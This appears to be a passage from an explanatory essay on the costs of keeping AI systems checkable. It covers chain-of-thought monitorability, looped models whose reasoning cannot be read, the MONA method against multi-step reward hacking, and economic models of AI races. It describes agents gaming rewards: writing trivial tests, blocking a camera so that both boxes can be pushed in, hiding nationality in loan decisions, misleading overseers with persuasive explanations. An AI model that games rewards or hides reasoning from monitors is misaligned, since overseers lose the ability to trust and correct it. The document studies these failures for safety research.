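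OpenAI counts the higher scores for actions as a clear improvement in two environments, where Astra's final answers mentioned more often that it had used the hint or other added information. But in two others, the difference came mainly from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

Astra can also do more than Sol without writing any reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute tested both models on mathematics problems that they had to answer immediately, and measured the difficulty of the problems they could solve by how long those problems take people. This measure, called a time horizon, was 30.9 minutes for Astra, up almost ninefold from 3.6 minutes for Sol. When a model solves a problem this way, a monitor can see only the model's actions. OpenAI has no current plans to offer customers a setting that turns reasoning off.

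OpenAI still judged Astra safe enough to release, because in its tests the model was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also began monitoring all external use in which Astra operates tools, "with significant compute cost", according to the overview, which gives no figure. This compute is in addition to any extra the developer uses to make the model write more.

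### The price of forgoing reasoning without text

A model can also reason without producing text at each step. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI built part of Astra with recurrent depth, also known as looped transformers. A standard language model passes each token through a stack of layers once, writes the next token, and starts again. A looped model sends its intermediate results through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. Each pass does some of the reasoning, but its results are numbers that people can't read.

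Kahn reports that studies have found that looped models can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. A developer who gave up all of that saving would need two to ten times as much computing power for the same performance, a tax of 100% to 900% by Leike's measure. Even 100% is far above the 6% to 19% that scan adds to the cell area of the benchmark chips discussed earlier.

That range probably overstates what a developer gives up to keep reasoning readable, because a model can use looping for part of its reasoning and write out the rest. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues said that OpenAI had limited the looping in Astra to keep its reasoning legible. If that works, the developer loses only what further looping would have saved. The article doesn't give the size of the models in the studies either, and a large saving in a small model may not carry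 over to a system like Astra.

The published comparisons don't show how much looping contributed to Astra's lower monitorability, because Astra and Sol are different models with different training. To measure the effect of looping, a developer would have to train two otherwise similar models, one with looping and one without, and compare their monitorability at equal capability, much as OpenAI compared models of different sizes. Pachocki thinks monitoring could become harder for reasons that don't depend on design changes such as looping.

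Cheaper computing is one commercial attraction. Another, Kahn notes, is that hiding part of a model's reasoning makes it harder for competitors to train a smaller model on its outputs. A developer can get that protection and keep the reasoning readable by withholding the text from customers while letting its own monitor read it.

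## Plans limited to what an overseer can foresee

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can sometimes reveal why the model chose a plan, but by then the model may have learnt plans that no reader would understand. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes a training method meant to keep an AI agent from learning such plans. The method rewards a step that has not yet produced a benefit only if an overseer expects the step to be useful.

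This is close to a rule that AI systems may act only on checkable plans, but the restriction applies during training. Training gives the agent no incentive to learn a plan whose steps the overseer would not have valued, and nobody inspects each plan once the agent is in use.

### Forecasts in place of later rewards

The method targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. Some reward hacking takes only one step, such as a chatbot telling users what they want to hear. Multi-step reward hacking needs at least two steps that work only in combination, such as blocking a sensor and later exploiting the blockage. Farquhar and colleagues expect this kind to be much harder to catch. The early steps may look harmless, and they can make the evaluation of later steps unreliable or lead the agent into situations that no person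 has seen before.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such schemes because it credits an early step with the rewards that follow it. At step *t*, it trains the agent to choose the action with the highest expected value of

*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces all the later rewards with a forecast:

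*r*ₜ + *A*ₜ.

The approval *A*ₜ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer estimates this without seeing what the action leads to. Training ignores later rewards, so all the foresight comes from the overseer.

Suppose an AI system runs a factory and earns one point for every ten parts that pass inspection. In its first step, it can either repair a worn machine or move the lamp over the inspection table. In its second step, the factory makes 100 parts. After the repair, 80 parts pass. After the system moves the lamp, all 100 pass, because scratches no longer show. The overseer has not thought about scratches and sees little point in moving the lamp. With γ = 1, the two methods score the first step as follows:

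| First step | Immediate reward | Later reward | Overseer's forecast | Ordinary total | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the machine | 0 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Move the lamp | 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

Ordinary training favours moving the lamp, but MONA favours the repair because moving the lamp does not look useful to the overseer. This works even if the overseer never discovers the trick.

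Now suppose that heat from the lamp had been warping the parts, so moving it really does produce 100 good parts. Every number in the table stays the same. MONA still favours the repair, and the factory loses 20 good parts, which is a cost of exclusion. If someone explains the problem to the overseer, the forecast for moving the lamp rises to 10, and MONA favours moving it instead.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent does. A MONA agent still has an incentive to make its current step look good, so the method does not address single-step reward hacking. It also does not rule out multi-step reward hacking. An agent might happen to carry out the first half of an exploit because the overseer liked that step for another reason, or it might have acquired a goal of its own earlier in training.

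### An agent that writes its own tests

One experiment imitates a developer who has to rely on an agent to help measure the agent's own work. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. It was given a small programming problem in ordinary English, such as deciding whether three lengths form an isosceles triangle. It first wrote ten tests, as a programmer practising test-driven development might, and then wrote a program. The reward depended on the share of those tests that the program passed.

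A fixed copy of the same model graded the tests. Its instructions were to give a test 1 point if the input was allowed and the expected answer was right, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 if neither was. Two tests of an addition program, one expecting 5 + 2 to equal 7 and the other expecting −1 + 2 to equal −1, would average 0.65. The scoring gave no credit for coverage, which is how much of the problem the tests check together.

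The grade for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program. Passing one more of the ten tests therefore added 0.1 to the total reward, while raising the average grade from 0.7 to 1 added only 0.03. Under ordinary training, the agent could gain a lot by writing easy tests.

David Lindner, a member of the team, described a typical result to Daniel Filan, who hosts an AI safety podcast. For a problem that involves counting items in a list, the agent might test only the empty list, where the right answer is 0, and then write a program that always returns 0. The tests are correct, but the program passes them without solving the problem.

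Farquhar and colleagues split 1,149 problems into 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. Each problem had ten to twenty independent tests that were not used to calculate rewards. The researchers trained ten agents with each method and gave both methods the same rewards. The only difference was that under ordinary training, the reward for the program also shaped how the agent wrote its tests.

The MONA agents earned lower rewards than the agents with ordinary training but did better on the independent tests. Farquhar and colleagues present the scores as graphs and don't state the size of either gap, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

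They had to handicap the model to get this result. Gemini already solved such problems well, so they told it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution, to leave room for training to improve it. They also penalised long programs, because an agent could otherwise pass any set of tests with a program that listed the ten inputs and returned the matching answers. Lindner said this single-step exploit still happened occasionally.

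Filan asked why the MONA agents did not write easy tests too, since the marking scheme gives easy and hard tests the same grade. Lindner replied that the model did not tend to write trivial tests to begin with, and MONA did not push it towards them. Lindner added that the grader probably gave more thorough tests higher grades, even though it was instructed to check only for correctness. The team did not run the experiment with a grader that ignored coverage.

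MONA therefore depended to some extent on an overseer whose vague preferences happened to be sound. Lindner considers this realistic, because a person who can't judge tests well would still find it odd if the same one were repeated. If the overseer were completely indifferent, the agent would have no reason to choose or avoid the exploit.

MONA also prevented an exploit in a loan-approval task, where ordinary training produced agents that passed on applicants' nationality in disguised form.

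### Blocking the camera

The test-writing task has only two steps, so Farquhar and colleagues studied longer plans in a simulated four-by-four grid containing an agent, two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. Its designers want it to push in only one box. A camera monitors the hole and ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. A six-step version of the intended solution would earn about 0.94 points, while a 20-step exploit would earn about 1.8.

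The researchers calculated the overseer's forecasts from an ideal solution to the intended task. They also varied the agent's horizon, the number of steps of real reward it took into account before relying on the forecast. The method is MONA when the horizon is one step and ordinary reinforcement learning when the horizon is as long as the whole task.

With accurate forecasts and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box, as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent blocked the camera more often.

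The researchers then added random errors to the forecasts. In one setting, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as large as the reward for a box. As the forecasts became noisier, agents with short horizons more often failed to push in any box. Longer horizons improved their performance because they could learn more from real rewards. Even with large errors, the researchers found a horizon at which the agent did the task well and left the camera alone.

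They also tried removing the forecasts. The agent then needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it exploited the camera less than an agent with very noisy forecasts did. A poor overseer can therefore make the agent less useful and also be worse for safety than having none.

The best horizon also depends on how complicated the exploit is. In another version, the boxes were partly transparent, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. When it needed more boxes, the exploit appeared only at longer horizons. In a real task, nobody knows in advance how many steps an exploit would take, so a cautious developer would have to choose a short horizon. That might sacrifice useful performance to guard against an exploit that is much harder than expected or doesn't exist.

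These results came from an exact calculation of the agent's best behaviour, but the method also worked with a small neural network. Ordinary training produced the exploit in two of three runs, while MONA produced the intended behaviour. When training started from a network that always exploited the camera, MONA removed that behaviour.

### A cost on one score and a gain on another

In the test-writing task, agents trained with MONA earned less of the training reward than ordinarily trained agents, but they wrote better programs, as measured by independent tests. Farquhar and colleagues think the lower reward follows more or less by definition, since ordinary training maximises the total reward and MONA does not.

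A developer who judges MONA by the training reward will therefore usually conclude that it makes the agent worse, even when the agent's real work has improved. Leike's measure of an alignment tax has the same weakness, because an honest model might not be able to match a score that another model got by cheating, however much compute the honest model used.

MONA improved the agent in this experiment, but that doesn't mean it usually would. The researchers built a task with a tempting exploit and weakened the model so that training would have an effect. Where the reward is accurate, there is no exploit to prevent, so MONA can at best match perfect ordinary training.

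### Forecasts learnt from examples

In the grid experiment, the overseer's forecasts started from a perfect solution to the intended task. Real overseers rarely have one, so a developer might train a model to make the forecasts. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried this in the same simulated world. One simple model estimated the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and another the probability that it would lead to the exploit. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

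| Training | Exploited the camera | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact forecasts | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learnt forecasts (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary training and exact forecasts come from data the DeepMind team released, so they confirm what the team reported but are not an independent repeat of its full training runs. The learnt forecasts are new. With them, there were no exploits, but nearly nine in ten attempts at the task failed.

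Heath trained the best of these agents for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each setting once. An agent that has barely learnt to push boxes has little opportunity to block a camera with one. Heath acknowledges that this may partly explain the absence of exploits, and that with longer training, either the agent might become competent or the exploit might return. The low success rate is equally hard to interpret, because more training might have raised it.

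Farquhar and colleagues' paper appeared at a major machine-learning conference, while Heath's is a preprint by an independent researcher and has not been peer reviewed. Neither shows how well MONA would work with a much stronger model on a realistic task. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped to demonstrate the method in more complex settings but had not managed to. When the project began, language-model agents were too weak to explore sensible strategies in those settings, so reinforcement learning had little to improve. By mid-2025, he expected such demonstrations to be much easier.

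### Move 37

Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA excludes good strategies as well as harmful ones if the overseer can't understand them. Their example is a move by AlphaGo, an AI system that learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself. In 2016 it played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder and baffled top players, but they later recognised it as brilliant. The researchers think a MONA agent would have found this move "difficult, if not impossible" to learn, because its value depended on foresight that surprised people.

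Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubts that this move is the best example. In the video of the match, Lee returns to the board after a break and thinks about the move for a long time instead of dismissing it. The commentators called it unusual but seemed to grasp some of the idea. Filan suspects that a top player asked to evaluate the move might have rated it highly, although a good amateur would not. He is more puzzled by some of the opening moves that Go programs have introduced. To see why such a move works, a player may have to follow the game for about ten more moves, in a game that typically lasts 200.

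If Filan is right, which moves are excluded depends on who the overseer is and how long they have to think. Lindner agreed that a team of experts debating each move might approve some that a single expert would reject, but he still expected some exceptionally good moves to be excluded.

In Go, excluding a strange move has no safety benefit, because the rules define winning exactly and a move that wins more games is better. In a task with a flawed reward, however, a strange strategy with a high score might be a discovery or an exploit. Suppose an overseer fails to foresee ten high-scoring strategies. Nine are good and worth 1 unit each, and one is an exploit that does 20 units of harm. Allowing all ten would produce a net loss of 11 units, so excluding them is worthwhile. If the exploit did only 5 units of harm, excluding all ten would forgo a net gain of 4 units.

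In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues judged that exploits still did limited harm. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures of some safety property and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They intended MONA mainly for future systems whose exploits people could no longer detect or fix in time.

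### Judging a plan and thinking of one

Restricting agents to foreseeable plans would exclude a great deal if overseers could approve only plans they might have thought of themselves. Farquhar and colleagues argue that evaluating a plan is easier than devising it and carrying it out. Lindner gave the example of supervising students, whose research proposals he often recognizes as great ideas though he would not have come up with them. He therefore expects that an agent trained on his approval could become much better at research than he is, and that approval from stronger researchers would improve it further.

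That is one researcher's experience of judging whether an idea is worth trying, not whether it will succeed. The advantage probably also varies by subject, as it did when small models judged written solutions. An overseer of a factory plan may easily recognise a clever construction schedule but be unable to tell whether a new alloy will last.

How much the rule excludes also depends on how the overseer makes the forecast. In the most restrictive version, the overseer asks whether a step would help if the overseer had to finish the task. This is among the safest options, but it excludes any plan the overseer could not complete. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues expect to suit many tasks, the overseer assumes the agent will continue and judges how useful the step seems. This allows more plans, because the overseer needs to see why a step helps but doesn't need the skill to carry out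 the rest.

A developer could go further and ask a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on results, to forecast how well a step will turn out. Such forecasters could recognise good plans that one overseer would miss. But they might notice that an exploit will earn a high reward and forecast that reward without mentioning the exploit, in which case the overseer would approve the step for the wrong reason.

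Forecasts based on trial runs carry a similar risk. In one task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion with the result a fixed model got when it completed the work. The agent learnt to influence that model, and the multi-step exploit returned. Letting the overseer see results would bring back some of the excluded plans but weaken the protection that justified excluding them.

Filan said an overseer's foresight is most dangerous when the overseer can predict that a step will lead to a high reward but not that the reward will come from cheating. An overseer who can't predict the reward won't approve the step because of it, and one who foresees the cheating will reject the step. For example, an AI system might propose an unusual company structure that the overseer correctly expects to make money, without seeing that the profits will come from something improper. Lindner thought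 such cases would be uncommon when a person imagines the consequences step by step, but he agreed that a prediction market could produce them.

An agent can also explain a step before the overseer judges it. This could help the overseer understand more good plans, much as translating a finished solution can make it easier to check. But the agent could also mislead the overseer with a persuasive explanation, which is a form of single-step reward hacking.

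The length of each step also matters. Lindner suggested that a developer might let an agent work on a research problem for an hour and judge its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result. A longer step gives the agent more freedom to use its own methods, but also more opportunity to do harm before anyone evaluates it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the longest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately. A better overseer therefore allows longer steps, and less is lost by excluding plans the overseer cannot foresee.

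Good forecasts take time and money. MONA saves a little computing by not passing rewards back through a long series of steps, but Lindner thought obtaining the approvals would probably cost more than that saved. However, agents in some of the team's experiments found good first steps sooner, so they may need less training. In Leike's terms, paying for approvals is a development tax, and any loss of good strategies is a performance tax.

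### Measuring what the restriction excludes

Farquhar and colleagues did not design any of their tasks to contain a good strategy that the overseer would miss. In the grid task, the forecasts came from a perfect solution, so the best plan was always among those the overseer could foresee. The experiments show what MONA can prevent, but they barely test whether it also rules out good strategies that the overseer cannot foresee.

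Two theorems in the paper limit the loss. If the overseer's forecasts equal the true value of each step under the best possible strategy, MONA finds a best possible strategy and the exclusion causes no loss. If the forecasts instead measure how well things would go if a particular expert took over after the step, MONA produces an agent that earns at least as much reward on average as the expert.

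In Go, for instance, the agent would assume that the expert will play the rest of the game and choose the move with the best prospects. That move is at least as good as the expert's own choice. The agent chooses every move this way, so it plays the whole game at least as well as the expert would. This guarantee assumes perfect training and exact forecasts, and it doesn't establish how much better than the expert the agent would play.

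Filan proposed testing this by training a Go program with MONA, using forecasts from an overseer program that plays about as well as a strong amateur, and seeing how much better than its overseer it becomes. Comparing it with a program trained in the ordinary way would measure the strength lost by excluding moves the overseer could not appreciate. Repeating the comparison with stronger overseers would show how quickly that loss shrinks. Lindner called it a great proposal. He didn't think DeepMind should retrain AlphaGo for it, but he pointed out that open-source versions exist and that training such a system is no longer very hard.

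## From overhead to competitive disadvantage

Filan's proposed experiment would measure a loss of playing strength, but a firm would also want to know how far behind its rivals that loss would put it. If extra computing power can make up the loss, a short calculation can express the gap as a number of months.

### Turning an overhead into a delay

Effective compute is the computing power that goes into training a model, multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Suppose every developer's effective compute grows *g*-fold a year, and a checkable system needs *k* times as much of it as an unrestricted system with the same abilities. A developer who accepts the restriction then has the abilities its rivals had *d* years earlier, where *g*^*d* = *k*. So

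*d* = ln *k* / ln *g*.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that each year the compute behind leading models grows about fivefold and algorithms become about three times as efficient, which together give *g* = 15. Efficiency is hard to measure and may be growing faster. At tenfold a year, *g* would be 50. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a lab's compute doubles every six months, which gives *g* = 4 if one ignores better algorithms.

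| Overhead | Delay if *g* = 4 | Delay if *g* = 15 | Delay if *g* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (*k* = 1.07) | 18 days | 9 days | 6 days |
| 100% (*k* = 2) | 6 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 900% (*k* = 10) | 20 months | 10 months | 7 months |

Scan adds an overhead of about 7% to a chip with few flip-flops. Kahn's figures imply an overhead of at most 900% for a developer who gives up looped models altogether.

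Epoch also estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months. With *g* = 15, an overhead of about 150% would set a leading developer back by that much. With an overhead of 100%, the developer would still be slightly ahead of open models, but with 900%, its customers could download a better model.

Faster progress, meaning a larger *g*, shortens the delay given by the formula but doesn't narrow the gap in effective compute, because rivals also gain more in each month of delay. The gap is *k*-fold whatever the value of *g*.

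### Running costs

The same formula works for the cost of running a model, if *g* is the yearly fall in the price of a fixed level of performance. Epoch reported in 2025 that such prices had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. A developer whose system costs twice as much to run can match a rival's present price in just under four months at the slower rate, or about five weeks at the faster one. If the system costs ten times as much to run, matching that price takes about a year at the slower rate and four months at the faster one.

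Falling prices leave the checkable system at a disadvantage, because its rival gets cheaper too. Suppose the unrestricted system costs $10 for a job and the checkable one $20. After a ninefold fall, they cost $1.11 and $2.22. The checkable system is still twice as expensive, but the difference has shrunk from $10 to $1.11 per job. A factory owner who commissions one plan a month will hardly notice that difference, but a company that runs the system millions of times a day will, and it may switch to the unrestricted one.

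### Costs that the formula misses

The formula covers only added overhead. If a rule excludes the best plans outright, there is no value of *k* to use, and the loss lasts until someone builds a better checker.

A restriction that slows research puts a developer further behind every year, while a fixed compute overhead sets it back once and the gap then stays the same length. If a rule makes research 10% slower, the developer has made 2.7 years' progress after three years, so it is 3.6 months behind, and after ten years it is a year behind. A modest restriction on the AI systems that do a developer's research could therefore set the developer back further than a large overhead on the products it sells.

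Gan's model gives a more detailed estimate for one critical period, which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Research speeds up as the models improve, but quadrupling the compute a lab devotes to research only doubles the pace. A lab that devotes half its compute to research finishes the period in 18 months, and one that devotes a quarter takes 22.1 months. This delay of about four months is shorter than the six months in the table because it builds up gradually and would approach six months only if the research went on for much longer.

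The time people spend reviewing plans does not shrink as computers improve. Suppose an AI system takes ten hours to draw up a factory plan and a person takes one hour to review it, so the review adds 10% to the time. If the system becomes a hundred times faster, it finishes in six minutes, and the same review makes the whole job 11 times as long as it would be without review. Machine checkers avoid this problem because they get faster along with the planner. The verifiers that Kirchner and colleagues trained worked at a thousandth of the prover's size. Review is still a bottleneck wherever a person has to make the judgement.

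### A race between two teams

Even nine days could matter if the first developer to finish takes everything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race, in which teams can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions.

Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the winner. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

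Take two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They are in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same *s*, and each wins half the time. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/µ. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/2. Neither team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost:

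*s* = µ / (2*e*), or full safety if µ is at least 2*e*.

With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, both teams choose *s* = 1/2, and half of all races end in disaster. Each team's expected payoff is 1/4. If both chose full safety, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would be 1/2. They take the risk anyway, because a team that moved to full safety alone would nearly always lose.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for more teams, and for teams that know their own capability or everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

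| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams lowers the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged. More teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. For example, in that case, with µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two.

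Knowledge of capabilities increases the danger, because a team that learns it is weak can compensate by taking risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind must cut precautions to stay ahead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) reach a more mixed result for states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Races are less risky when everyone's capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

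In Armstrong and colleagues' model, µ measures how much the teams differ in skill relative to how much full safety delays them, so it depends on the delays calculated above. Suppose differences in skill are worth a lead of up to four months. Then µ is about 13 if full safety delays a team by nine days, and 4/3 if it delays a team by three months. For two teams with *e* = 1 that know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster is about 7% in the first case and 56% in the second. The exact percentages mean little, since the model assumes that a team with no precautions always causes a disaster. But the comparison suggests that even in a bitter race, teams may keep a restriction that causes only a short delay, because they gain so little by dropping it.

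### Rivals who fall behind

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once. In a longer race, a team's willingness to take risks may depend on its position. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between states that can deploy a technology before they have learnt how to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state holds back unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly close, it cuts corners on safety in the hope of gaining the advantage, and the shared danger falls if it draws level.

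*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports part of this. Participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's previous choice. A similar game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) shows why the unsafe option is tempting to a company that is behind. In each round, a company advances 1 step if it chooses the safe option and 1.5 if it chooses the unsafe one, so a company one step behind a safe rival can catch up in two rounds by choosing the unsafe option both times. The race lasts nine rounds on average, the company in front wins a prize of 100, and each unsafe choice raises the chance that a company loses everything it has earned. Playing for points is very different from running an AI firm, but the finding suggests that any restriction that makes a careful developer fall behind may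 also give it a reason to abandon the restriction.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can fail to reduce the danger, because rivals then deploy riskier versions than they would have before. Checkers could have a similar effect. A firm that can check plans cheaply may approve bolder ones, which would trade some of the safety the checker provides for speed.

### When firms would rather slow down

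*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that firms may race even when a disaster would also ruin the firm that caused it. In its model, they race however large the shared catastrophe would be. A firm that expects its rival to go ahead regardless will face the danger whether or not it holds back, so the size of the catastrophe gives it little reason to wait.

Firms that can watch and respond to each other have more options. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time while knowledge of safety advances at a steady, slower rate. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If profits grow by 20% a year when both firms race and by 10% when both keep pace with safety, racing adds 10 percentage points to growth. Both firms are then better off keeping pace with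 safety only if racing brings a risk of disaster above roughly 10% a year.

Whether two firms race or show restraint depends on the level of risk and on what each expects of the other. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. In a middle range, both are equilibria, so two firms in the same position could do either. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. If firms can hide their latest systems for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

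*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a firm that stops can never start again, and each firm suspects its rival of being a type that never stops. In this model, trust matters as much as information. If the suspicion is strong enough, both firms race until the disaster comes. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can make matters worse before it makes them better, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

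Gan estimates how much of the labs' hurry comes from competing to finish first. In his illustrative model, three labs each weigh an earlier finish against their own share of the danger. When they race, they get through the critical period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research that serves their joint interest, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1%. Gan attributes this difference in risk to the contest and to the labs' disregard for harm to each other. If he removes the contest first, so that no lab gains by finishing ahead of the others, more than 90% of the difference disappears. The contest's share is smaller if he removes it second, and averages 65% over the two orders. That average drops to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe.

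The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the labs would race that fast. The model therefore can't show that real labs behave this way. It also leaves customers out of the labs' payoffs, which removes one reason to be careful. The model's more useful result is that when one lab restrains itself alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than it would if the same limit bound every lab. A developer that adopts checkable plans alone might likewise lose ground without making the industry much safer.

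*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the premise that racing is in a racer's interest. The usual case for racing treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning, and that one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to race too. If so, the more pessimistic models use the wrong payoffs.

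### The case that unrestricted systems win

Competition can erode a restriction even when no one is racing to finish first. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that only advise people ("tools") will lose to systems that act on their own ("agents").

His economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, which limits how much anyone can speed up a process by improving one part of it. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, speeding up the rest can never more than double the system's speed. As the machine improves, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay, as in the factory review above. Eventually it may be worthwhile to replace the person, even with a system that is worse in other respects.

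Branwen adds that the person may stop contributing anything. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose between moves that several programs suggested. Branwen says that by about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick, and that people now mostly help by preparing openings.

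His second argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, run experiments and decide how long to compute will learn more from the same resources than one that passively receives its data. An agent can always choose just to give advice, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool.

That last step is sound but weak, because it doesn't establish how much better the agent is. It is like observing that the best plan overall is at least as good as the best checkable plan, which is true even if the two are equal. The chess example is stronger evidence, though chess, like Go, has exact rules, and the worst result of a mistake is a lost game.

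Branwen's argument also applies only partly to checkable plans. In Drexler's scheme, AI systems act only on plans that have passed a check, and other AI systems do much of the checking. By Amdahl's law, the remaining human decisions still limit the speed of the whole process, but a developer can reduce their number by letting people approve longer plans or set rules in advance. Branwen's second argument is harder to avoid, because if a system learns best by trying things whose value nobody can explain beforehand, a rule against unexplained actions prevents some of its learning.

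Branwen grants that laws, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there." He treats these as obstacles to what customers want, but customers also want to avoid disasters, and much of the opposing argument depends on this.

### The case that safety can pay

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) begin by asking why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not keep cutting safety until their products are barely worth selling. They think the most plausible explanation is that customers, courts and regulators make these companies bear more of the cost of their failures. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it even when its rivals are close.

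They doubt that these pressures are strong enough in AI yet. Customers can't easily judge how safe a system is. Many of the people it harms will not be customers, and a disaster could cost more than the company or its insurer could pay. But courts and regulators can strengthen the incentives, and companies can cooperate if enough of them would prefer a safer industry.

A small example shows how penalties and trust work together. Suppose two firms each earn 6 if both check their plans carefully and 3 if neither does. If only one is careful, it earns 0 and the careless one earns 8. Each firm therefore earns more by being careless, whatever the other does. Now suppose liability and lost customers cost a careless firm 2.5. If the other firm is careful with probability *p*, being careful earns 6*p*, and being careless earns 5.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*). Being careful now earns more if *p* is above one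 half, so a firm needs to trust its rival somewhat, but not completely. If the penalty were above 3, a firm would earn more by being careful even if it expected its rival to be careless.

Askell and colleagues list other changes with similar effects, such as raising the shared gains from cooperation or limiting what a firm loses if its rival does not reciprocate. They point to the US nuclear industry, where plant operators set up an organisation to inspect one another. That organisation has a better reputation than a similar scheme among chemical companies, possibly because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real penalties.

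*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows that competition can even increase spending on safety. It considers a market in which several firms build products on one company's language model and pay when the model gives bad advice or offends a customer. A firm that has fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so the firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit. However, the company that supplies the model may invest too little, because it captures only part of the benefit. The supplier is also the one that would have to make an AI system's plans checkable, so the result is less encouraging for that restriction than it first appears. The analysis covers ordinary errors and leaves out catastrophes.

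A restriction can also survive without penalties or trust if it saves the firm money, as scan did by making chips cheaper to test. Firms would have a reason to use a checker that caught expensive mistakes in factory plans even if courts didn't penalize them for going without one.

### How much a short lead is worth

The two sides disagree more about what happens to a firm that keeps a costly restriction than about whether firms feel pressure to drop it. The outcome depends mostly on how much a short lead is worth, and on whether a careless competitor's lead becomes permanent before customers and courts can punish its failures.

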